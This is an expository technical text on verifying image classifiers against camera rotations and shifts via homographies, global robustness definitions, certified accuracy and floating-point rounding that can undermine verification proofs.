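If the scene is flat, the change from one view to another is a homography, a mapping that takes straight lines to straight lines. As with rotation, the program works backwards from each pixel (u, v) of the new image to a source point (u′, v′) in the old one:

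u′ = (h₁₁u + h₁₂v + h₁₃) / (h₃₁u + h₃₂v + h₃₃)

v′ = (h₂₁u + h₂₂v + h₂₃) / (h₃₁u + h₃₂v + h₃₃).

The nine numbers h form a 3×3 matrix. For rotation, scaling, shearing and shifts, the shared denominator is 1. In a perspective change, the denominator varies across the image because some parts of the scene move closer to the camera and others move farther away.

For the mapping from the old view to the new one, the matrix is

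H = K (R − t nᵀ/d) K⁻¹.

K contains the focal length and the image centre, R is the camera's rotation, and t describes its shift. The flat surface faces direction n and lies at distance d from the camera. The inverse of H maps points back to their source points.

The surface matters only if the camera moves to a different place. When a camera shifts sideways, nearby objects move further across the image than distant ones, so the program needs each point's distance. On a known flat surface, a point's position in the image determines its distance. When the camera only turns, t is zero and the formula doesn't depend on the surface. Durand and colleagues point out that the results for roll, pitch and yaw therefore don't require a flat scene.

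### The closed form for yaw

Let f be the focal length, measured in pixels, and measure u and v from the image centre. A pixel at horizontal position u sees the scene at an angle α = arctan(u/f) from the camera's line of sight. After the camera turns right by ψ, the same pixel sees whatever was at the angle α + ψ before, so its source point is at

u′ = f · tan(α + ψ) = f · (f sin ψ + u cos ψ) / (f cos ψ − u sin ψ).

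The vertical coordinate is

v′ = f · v / (f cos ψ − u sin ψ).

These are the formulas that Durand and colleagues derive from the matrix.

The result depends on the focal length f, which a scanned digit does not have, so Durand and colleagues chose values that gave reasonable changes and similar angles across their datasets. They report that the denominator reaches zero only at yaw angles between 72° and 90°. For a pixel at the edge of the image, it reaches zero at 90° minus the pixel's angle from the line of sight. The 72° limit puts the edge about 18° from the line of sight, so the whole image spans about 36°. For a 28×28 digit, this gives a focal length of roughly 42 pixels.

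With f = 42, a yaw of 5° moves the source points of the central pixels by 42 · tan 5° ≈ 3.7 pixels, and those at the left and right edges by about 3.9 and 4.2 pixels respectively. The vertical stretching is only 2% to 3%. A 5° yaw is therefore mostly a sideways shift by 13% of the image's width, with a slight change of perspective. A 5° roll moves the corner pixels by only 1.7 pixels and leaves the middle almost unchanged.

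### How the pixel bounds carry over

Durand and colleagues change only the formula for the source point. They keep bilinear interpolation and the piecewise-linear bounds of Batten and colleagues, including the Lipschitz correction.

The correction needs an upper bound on the source point's speed. From the formula above, the horizontal speed is f/cos²(α + ψ), which is highest at one end of the range. For f = 42, the speed is at least 0.73 pixels per degree, compared with 0.33 for the corner pixel in a roll. The formula fails where the denominator is zero, but a yaw of a few degrees stays far from those angles.

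The white bar from the earlier sections shows how yaw affects the bounds. The pixel in row 13, column 23, one column from the right end of the bar, stays white until the camera has turned about 1.3° to the right. It then darkens as its source point leaves the bar, and is black from about 2.6° to 5°. The region between the lines is convex and must contain this curve, so even the best lines are about 0.65 apart at 2.6°. The verifier therefore has to allow for a light grey pixel at an angle where the pixel is black. Splitting the range into smaller pieces would remove most of this slack.

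Durand and colleagues also sped up the earlier program. It now computes the bounds for an MNIST digit under a 5° roll in 7 seconds instead of 88 on the same laptop. In April 2026 they corrected their version of the older code, which had left the slope of the fitted line out of the Lipschitz limit. Such an omission can make a bound unsound, because the program may shift the line too little. They don't state whether they recomputed their results afterwards.

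### Results on digits, small photographs and traffic signs

The main experiment used 100 images from each dataset and networks from VNN-COMP. The table gives the percentage of images for which the verifier, VENUS, proved that the correct label stays the same.

| Camera movement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs (GTSRB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, 0° to 5° | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch, 0° to 5° | 5% | 10% | 0% |
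| Yaw, 0° to 5° | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Forward, 0 to 1 m | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Sideways, 0 to 1 m | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| Vertical, 0 to 1 m | 53% | 24% | 0% |
| Checks that timed out, all movements | 0 | 2 | 178 |

The roll results cover only angles from 0° to 5°, which is half of the ±5° range. The full property must also hold from −5° to 0°, so it can't be true for more images than the one-sided property.

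According to Durand and colleagues, results are better for roll and sideways movement because these reduce to a rotation and a shear, simple changes that training often includes. For roll, how far the pixels move probably matters at least as much. At the focal length estimated above, a yaw or pitch of 5° moves every pixel of a digit more than twice as far as a roll moves the corners.

In the simplified formulas, the flat surface is the ground below a level camera, so a sideways movement shears its image. This fits a road marking or a runway. An upright sign that faces the camera would only shift across the image, so the results for movements in metres, 73% and 83%, are weak evidence about such signs.

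### Counterexamples and undecided cases

The 0% proved for traffic signs reflects undecided checks as well as failures. Of the 600 checks (six movements for each of 100 images), 178 timed out. Even if all of these had ended in proofs, the average share proved would be only 30%. The paper's more detailed table, which gives timeouts for each movement, lists none for this network, which conflicts with the total of 178.

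The other 422 checks ended with neither a proof nor a timeout. The classifier may have mislabelled some of these images before the camera moved, and such images can't count as robust. For the rest, VENUS must have found an input that satisfies the pixel bounds and gets the wrong label. As in the tests by Batten and colleagues, that input may be an image that no camera movement produces, so the number of real counterexamples is unknown. An attack that tests actual camera angles would have quickly confirmed many of them, but Durand and colleagues don't report one.

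On a wider CIFAR-10 network, VENUS proved the property for yaw on 6 images and timed out on 50, so the share provable with the same bounds could be anywhere from 6% to 56%. On the network in the table, it proved 7 and timed out on 1, so timeouts create much less uncertainty there.

The traffic-sign results also come from a single small network, and Durand and colleagues note that earlier work had found networks from this benchmark fragile under pixel noise. The pictures are close crops of single signs. If they too span about 36°, a sign 60 cm wide fills the view only from about a metre away. From 20 m, the same sign spans less than 2°, and a 5° yaw would move it by about three times its own width. In a car, another program would have to find the sign again and crop the new image for the classifier. The yaw property for a crop is therefore a poor model of a turning camera on a road.

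### Wider angles and different padding

On MNIST, the share of images proved robust falls steadily as the yaw range widens. The shifts in the table are based on the estimated focal length of 42 pixels.

| Yaw range | Shift at the image centre | Images proved |
|---|---|---|
| 0° to 1° | 0.7 pixels | 76% |
| 0° to 2° | 1.5 pixels | 68% |
| 0° to 3° | 2.2 pixels | 57% |
| 0° to 4° | 2.9 pixels | 41% |
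| 0° to 5° | 3.7 pixels | 25% |
| 0° to 10° | 7.4 pixels | 0% |

The result was also 0% at 15° and 20°. MNIST digits have a black margin about four pixels wide, so most stay just inside the frame at a 5° yaw, but a 10° yaw pushes part of many digits out. Some of the failures at 10° are therefore probably real, and others are probably due to looser bounds. Durand and colleagues name splitting as the usual remedy for loose bounds but report no yaw results with it, so the table doesn't show how many failures each cause explains. In the digit experiments with DeepG, finer splitting settled every undecided image.

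Yawing the camera also leaves an empty strip along one side of the image. For a CIFAR-10 image and a 5° yaw, the strip is about four pixels wide. Durand and colleagues tested five ways to fill it.

| Padding | Proved, yaw 0° to 2.5° | Proved, yaw 0° to 5° |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 34% | 7% |
| Grey | 33% | 7% |
| Repeated border pixels | 42% | 8% |
| Mirror image | 42% | 9% |
| Opposite side of the image | 35% | 7% |

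At 2.5°, padding with a repeated or mirrored copy of the picture gave 8 more proofs per 100 images than padding with black. Durand and colleagues attribute this to the hard edge that black padding creates, which makes the image unlike the network's training images. At 5°, the choice of padding made almost no difference, and mirror padding didn't change the traffic-sign results either.

A real camera rotation would bring new scenery into the strip, which no padding rule can supply. A developer who has the full camera frame can avoid most of the problem by applying the homography to the whole frame before cropping.

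### The runway classifier

Super-DeepG, which Cohen and colleagues built for runway detection, handles only changes within the image plane, so it covers an aircraft's roll but not its pitch or yaw. Durand and colleagues tested all three rotations on a simpler task. Their classifier decides whether a runway is visible, which could help a pilot decide whether to continue an approach or go around.

The runway classifier was trained on LARD, a dataset of landing approaches, with the images shrunk to 32×32 so that the verifier could process them. An image was labelled as showing a runway if the runway covered more than 25 pixels, and as showing none if it covered less than one. Images in between were left out. Training included random rotations of up to 10° and random perspective changes, but no robustness objective. The classifier labelled 594 of the 656 test images correctly and missed 26 of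 the 187 runways.

The verification used only images the classifier had labelled correctly. It certified 16% of them for camera shifts of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of 1°.

The result for shifts is surprisingly low, given that a 10 cm shift hardly changes the view from an aircraft. On a typical 3° approach, the camera is about 50 m above the ground 1 km from touchdown. At that height, a sideways shift of 10 cm moves each point on the ground by at most about 0.03 of a pixel in a 32×32 image. Ordinary data augmentation covers far larger changes.

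The bounds may partly explain this result. In the benchmark experiments, Durand and colleagues set the tolerance of the Lipschitz correction to 0.01, and their procedure moves each line by at least that amount. If they used the same setting for the runway images, every pixel could vary by 0.01 in either direction even without camera movement. For a 10 cm shift, this slack may be as large as the change the shift causes. A network without robust training is often hard to verify under pixel noise of that size, so the 16% may be due more to the noise than to the shift. Real failures are more plausible for 1° rotations, which move the image much further. The paper does not report the number of counterexamples or timeouts for either test.

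### What the model of the camera assumes

The formulas assume an ideal pinhole camera. A real lens bends straight lines, so the developer has to know its distortion and correct the image first. For camera shifts, the scene must also be flat and unobstructed from every camera position in the range. Runways and road markings nearly meet these conditions, but a sign with a tree in front of it doesn't, because the tree hides different parts of the sign as the camera moves.

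Smoothing can handle scenes that aren't flat. Durand and colleagues cite work by Hanjiang Hu and others (2022 to 2024) that uses "pixel-wise smoothing" to certify classifiers against camera motion. The method requires a point cloud, a list of the 3D positions of points in the scene, to compute how far each part of the image moves when the camera shifts. A point 5 m away moves ten times as far across the image as one 50 m away, and a single photograph doesn't show how far away each point is. This requirement may be reasonable for a developer with laser scans of a road. The homography method needs only the photograph, the camera's calibration and, for shifts, the position of the flat surface. It verifies the original network instead of a smoothed version.

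## Why the property is local, and what a proof for one image leaves out

Each proof in the earlier sections concerns a single image. For digits, it would be a mistake to require the stronger guarantee that every possible image keeps its label when turned by up to 5°, though a developer might prefer it.

If a classifier keeps the label of every image under rotations within ±5°, an upright 6 turned by 5° has the same label as the original. The turned 6 is also an image, so it keeps its label through another 5°. After 36 steps, the shape has turned by 180° and reads as a 9, but the label is still the same. The classifier must therefore be wrong about either the 6 or the 9.

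The argument assumes exact rotations, so that 36 turns of 5° equal one turn of 180°. This fails with bilinear interpolation, because each turn averages the pixels again. By a rough calculation, 36 turns blur a 28×28 digit by two to three pixels, about the width of a pen stroke. The chain then ends at a blurred image instead of a clean 9, so it no longer strictly proves that the 6 and the 9 get the same label.

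A proof for one test image doesn't extend to further rotations, even when the rotations are exact. The proof for the upright 6 covers only angles from −5° to 5°, and going further would take a second proof, centred on the rotated image. DeepG could therefore prove robustness to rotations of up to ±30° for all 98 correctly classified digits without contradiction, even though six 30° steps make a half turn, which turns a 6 into a 9.

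A classifier that labels both the 6 and the 9 correctly must violate the ±5° property somewhere in the rotation from one to the other. Suppose its label changes from 6 to 9 at 90°. Every starting position between 85° and 95° then fails, because the range around it includes angles on both sides of the change. Few developers would mind these failures, since the digits are lying on their sides. With a local property, the developer chooses which images should have stable labels.

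### Global robustness compares two inputs

The stronger guarantee is a form of global robustness:

for all x and all θ in [−5°, 5°]: label(R_θ x) = label(x).

The formula for global robustness looks almost the same as the local one, but x is now a variable. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) explains how this changes what counts as a counterexample. In a local property, the reference image is fixed and its class is known, so one run of the network shows whether another input is a counterexample. Without a fixed reference, a counterexample is a pair of nearby inputs with different labels, so a single output can't show a violation.

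A condition that relates several runs of the same network is called a hyperproperty. For two runs, it consists of a set 𝒳 of input pairs and a set 𝒴 of acceptable combinations of inputs and outputs:

for all (x₁, x₂) in 𝒳: (x₁, x₂, N(x₁), N(x₂)) is in 𝒴.

Boetius and Leue turn this into an ordinary verification problem by building a larger network. Its first part generates the pairs, two copies of the classifier process them, and its last part returns a number that is negative exactly when the outputs break the rule. An existing verifier then only has to show that this number is never negative.

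They leave experiments to future work, and rotation isn't among their examples. Proving the global property for rotation would be harder than using the angle encoding described earlier, where the original pixels were constants and only their weights depended on θ. The verifier would have to bound products of unknown pixels and unknown weights, and analyse twice as many ReLUs.

For pixel balls, no useful classifier can satisfy the global property. At a radius of 0.1, any image can be changed into any other in ten steps, each moving every pixel a tenth of the way, so all images must share one label. The property can hold for some other kinds of change. Quarter turns only rearrange the pixels, so a classifier that sorts images by their total brightness satisfies it. Exact rotation never turns a 6 into a 3, so a classifier that ignores orientation could tell those two apart, though it couldn't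 tell a 6 from a 9. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, therefore go slightly too far when they rule out the global property for every non-trivial kind of change because some images always lie next to a class boundary.

### Allowing for class boundaries

The global definition of Katz and colleagues makes global robustness satisfiable by limiting how much the scores change instead of fixing the label. If scores run from 0 to 1 and may change by 0.05 per step, a score can fall from 1 to 0 well within 36 steps, so the 6 can become a 9. But two classes with scores of 0.51 and 0.49 may also swap places in one step. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen object that such a property misses what matters for a classifier. It still guarantees that the label stays the same in one step for any image whose top two scores differ by more than 0.1, twice the permitted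 change.

A second proposal, which Boetius and Leue take from Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), adds an output that means "not robust here". Two nearby inputs must then have the same label unless the classifier abstains on at least one of them. As a 6 is rotated into a 9, the classifier has to abstain over a gap of more than 5°. A classifier that always abstains also satisfies the property, so the property is informative only together with the share of real images that get a label.

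A classifier can decide in milliseconds whether to abstain on any input. Let L be a limit on how fast its margin over any other class can change anywhere in the input space, and let r be the radius to cover. The classifier answers only if its margin exceeds L · r. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) describes this check. The radius is measured in pixel values, though. The standard radius in the paper's MNIST experiments is an ℓ2 distance of 0.3, which would cover a turn of only about 0.4° for the white-bar image.

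Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen instead restrict the property to images that the network classifies with a margin of at least δ:

for all x and all permitted changes: if the margin at x is at least δ, the label stays the same.

Every image between the 6 and the 9 that is within 5° of the label change must then have a margin below δ. The verifier, VHAGaR, searches for the smallest δ that makes the property true. One experiment covered every image that an MNIST network classifies as a 2, and blackened a 3×3 square in the middle. Within three hours, VHAGaR found the exact margin above which blackening the square can never change the label from 2 to 3. Across the experiments, its upper and lower bounds on δ were still 1.9 apart on average after three hours, compared with 154.7 for Marabou.

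A property that covers every image also covers meaningless noise. One noisy pattern with a high margin can push δ above the margins of ordinary digits, and the guarantee then covers none of those digits. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen would prefer to restrict the property to meaningful images, but these generally have no formal definition.

In *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024), Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues applied a similar threshold, but to softmax confidence, the highest of the probabilities a network computes from its scores. They extended Marabou to approximate softmax and used binary search to find the lowest confidence at which a network is globally robust.

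### The developer vouches for the label

Neither a local nor a global proof checks the developer's assumption that the rotation preserves the true label. If a developer specifies rotations of up to ±180° for an image of a 6 and the verifier returns "unsat", the proof is correct, but it establishes a defect, because the network still classifies the image as a 6 when it is upside down and should be labeled a 9.

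Some traffic signs change meaning under smaller rotations than digits do. On German roads, a blue disc with a white arrow pointing down to the right tells drivers to pass on the right. A quarter turn clockwise makes it the sign for passing on the left. A range of ±5° is harmless here, but at one end of a ±45° range the arrow points straight down, halfway between the two signs. Mirroring the image also turns one sign into the other. Pei and colleagues included mirror reflection among the changes that should preserve a label, which suits most ImageNet photographs but would be wrong for this sign. A no-entry sign, by contrast, looks the same upside down, so a sensible range of rotations can differ from class to class.

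The correct label can also depend on what caused the rotation. If the camera lies on its side, a pass-right sign may look like a pass-left sign, but drivers still have to pass on the right. An upright camera in front of a real pass-left sign would record the same picture, so no classifier can label both correctly from the pixels alone. The range of rotations therefore has to stay well short of the angle at which the two signs look the same.

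Even the label of the unrotated image may be doubtful. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, found MNIST images that look alike to people but have different labels. If a dataset labels an image as a 7 but most people would read it as a 1, proving the true-label property for that image certifies an answer most people would reject.

### What certified accuracy says about unseen images

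Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen point out that robustness in one set of neighbourhoods doesn't logically imply robustness in others. Certified accuracy can still support a statistical conclusion about new images, as ordinary test accuracy can.

Super-DeepG certified 98 of 100 MNIST images for rotations within ±30°. If these were a random sample of the images the classifier will be given, a 95% confidence interval for the share of all such images that Super-DeepG could certify would run from about 93% to 99.8%. For the smoothed ImageNet classifier, with 152 of 500 images certified, the same assumption gives an interval from about 26% to 35%. Both intervals are for the share of images with a proof, which can differ from the share that has the property.

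The estimate of certified accuracy depends on which images are in the test set. Suppose a verifier can certify 90% of daytime photographs of signs and 40% of those taken at night. A test set with 5% night photographs gives a certified accuracy of 87.5%, but if half of the photographs in use are taken at night, the true figure is 65%. Proofs about the test images would not reveal this difference. The estimate is also too optimistic if the developer tried many networks on the same test images and kept the best one. It offers little protection against someone who chooses images deliberately, since that person can look for ones without a proof.

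Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, build the distribution of inputs into the property itself. They regard local robustness as too weak, because it says nothing about inputs nobody selected, and global robustness as too strong for real networks. Their probabilistic robustness requires that

Pr( ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ k · ‖x′ − x‖, given ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ ) ≥ 1 − ε,

where x and x′ are random draws from the input distribution. For nearly all pairs of similar inputs, in other words, the outputs must be similar too.

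To check this, their algorithm first encloses all pairs that might violate the condition, then samples within that region to estimate the probability of a violation. The paper reports no experiments, and the algorithm needs a known input distribution, which nobody has for road photographs. Mangal and colleagues suggest using a standard distribution instead, but a result for, say, normally distributed pixel values would apply to noise rather than to road photographs. Testing on randomly chosen road photographs at least uses the right kind of image.

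### How little the neighbourhoods cover

Geng and colleagues make a more basic criticism, that the usual approach defines correct behaviour only around known examples. They call this "data as specification". They measured the largest pixel difference between each pair of MNIST images of the same digit. For every digit, even the closest pair differed by more than 0.05, the largest radius in the 2021 verification competition. Proofs at that radius around all the training images would therefore cover none of the test images.

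A proof about rotations covers even less of the input space, because the rotations of one image form a curve, which has no volume. Another person's handwritten 7 is almost never an exact rotation of the original, so the proof almost never covers it.

Geng and colleagues instead describe a class by the states of neurons inside the network. For each digit, they list the neurons that are active, and those that are inactive, for at least 99% of its training images. An input follows the pattern if all the listed neurons are in the listed state. Marabou proved that a network with four layers of 256 neurons labels every input that follows the pattern for the digit 1 as a 1. This pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84%. The abstract gives this as 84% of the data on MNIST, but the figure applies only to the digit 1. By their counts, the patterns for all ten digits cover 78% of the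 test images, though the paper reports the full proof only for the 1.

If the list contains only neurons that behave the same way for all the training images of a digit, rather than 99% of them, the pattern for the 1 covers 1,124 of the test images. But some inputs then follow the patterns of two digits at once, so the patterns can't both guarantee their labels. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024), a follow-up, looks for patterns with as few neurons as possible, since these cover larger regions and may include more unseen images.

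Local proofs cover little of the input space, but nearly all of that space is noise, so covering more of it is not valuable in itself. Test accuracy covers only a finite number of points, and people still rely on it as an estimate. Limited coverage is a valid objection to presenting a collection of local proofs as a definition of the digit 7, but a much weaker objection to using them as a sample.

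A developer can tell which images are rotations of a given 7 by up to 5° either way without running the network, but which images follow an activation pattern depends on the network, and retraining changes the pattern. A 1 rotated by 5° is also not guaranteed to follow the pattern, since 16% of unrotated 1s don't.

Combining the two ideas has the same problem. Geng and colleagues took seven MNIST images with known counterexamples within a radius of 0.05 and restricted the property to inputs that also follow the pattern. Marabou could then prove it for all seven. The classifier still mislabels the counterexamples, but the new precondition excludes them. The restricted proof could be useful if the deployed system also rejects inputs that don't follow the pattern.

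### Proofs in real arithmetic, networks in floating point

Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but the deployed program rounds its results. In single precision, the usual format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216. Computed from left to right, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 is therefore 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 1. The result depends on the order of the additions, which can vary with the hardware, the software library and the number of images processed at once.

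Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding can make a network violate a property that has been proved for it. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier, and five implementations of the same networks. They adjusted the brightness of test images until MIPVerify could only just prove the property, then searched the neighbourhood of each adjusted image for one that the implementation mislabelled. They found one in 82 of 320 cases. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, proved the property for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the adjusted ones, because its bounds were too loose to prove borderline cases.

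However, slack isn't a guarantee. Murray tested a formally verified certifier that computes in exact arithmetic. He searched three ordinarily trained networks at the standard radii and found no certified test image with a mislabelled neighbour. He found false certificates only for specially constructed images, at radii of about two millionths or less. Murray then altered the networks' parameters to magnify rounding errors. The MNIST network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but 24 of its 9,549 certificates were now demonstrably false. For the CIFAR-10 network, 370 certificates (7.9%) were demonstrably false.

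Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks whose behaviour depends on where they run. One of them classified 98.11% of MNIST test images correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. None of the eight verifiers they tested detected all of the manipulated networks. DeepPoly missed some even though it rounds its bounds outwards. These bounds contain the exact result and the result of adding in the same order and precision as the verifier, but adding in a different order can give a value outside them.

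Murray's results suggest that, for a developer who trained the network, rounding is a minor concern for the ±5° property unless the margin is close to zero. But someone who receives a finished network from an untrusted supplier can't rely on a proof that assumes real arithmetic.

Cameras usually store each pixel as one of 256 levels. This rounding can shift a pixel's value by up to 0.002, which is tens of thousands of times the rounding error of a single-precision number. The stored picture of a rotated digit is therefore generally not on the curve of exact rotations. A developer can allow for this by widening every pixel's bounds by 0.002.

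For rounding inside the network, several remedies exist, each with a condition attached:

- Proving the property for a slightly larger neighbourhood is tempting, but Jia and Rinard warn that it guarantees nothing, since rounding errors can be much larger in some networks.
- A solver that uses exact fractions removes the verifier's own errors. It is likely to be slow, and its result applies only to a network that also runs in exact arithmetic.
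- Outward rounding works if the verifier follows the precision and order of operations of the deployed program. Szász and colleagues expect any practical solution to need such strong assumptions about the environment.
- Coarse quantisation restricts the network's values to multiples of a fixed step. If the step is large enough, rounding to the nearest multiple removes the differences between implementations. Jia and Rinard note that researchers have studied the training and verification of such networks much less.

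Murray's own remedy is to compute how far rounding can move the scores anywhere in the neighbourhood and to require a correspondingly larger margin. The resulting certifier rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted and, except on CIFAR-10, few correct ones. It still took only milliseconds per image. It handles ℓ2 balls and fully connected networks, so a version for rotations would need a bound on the rounding in the rotation step.
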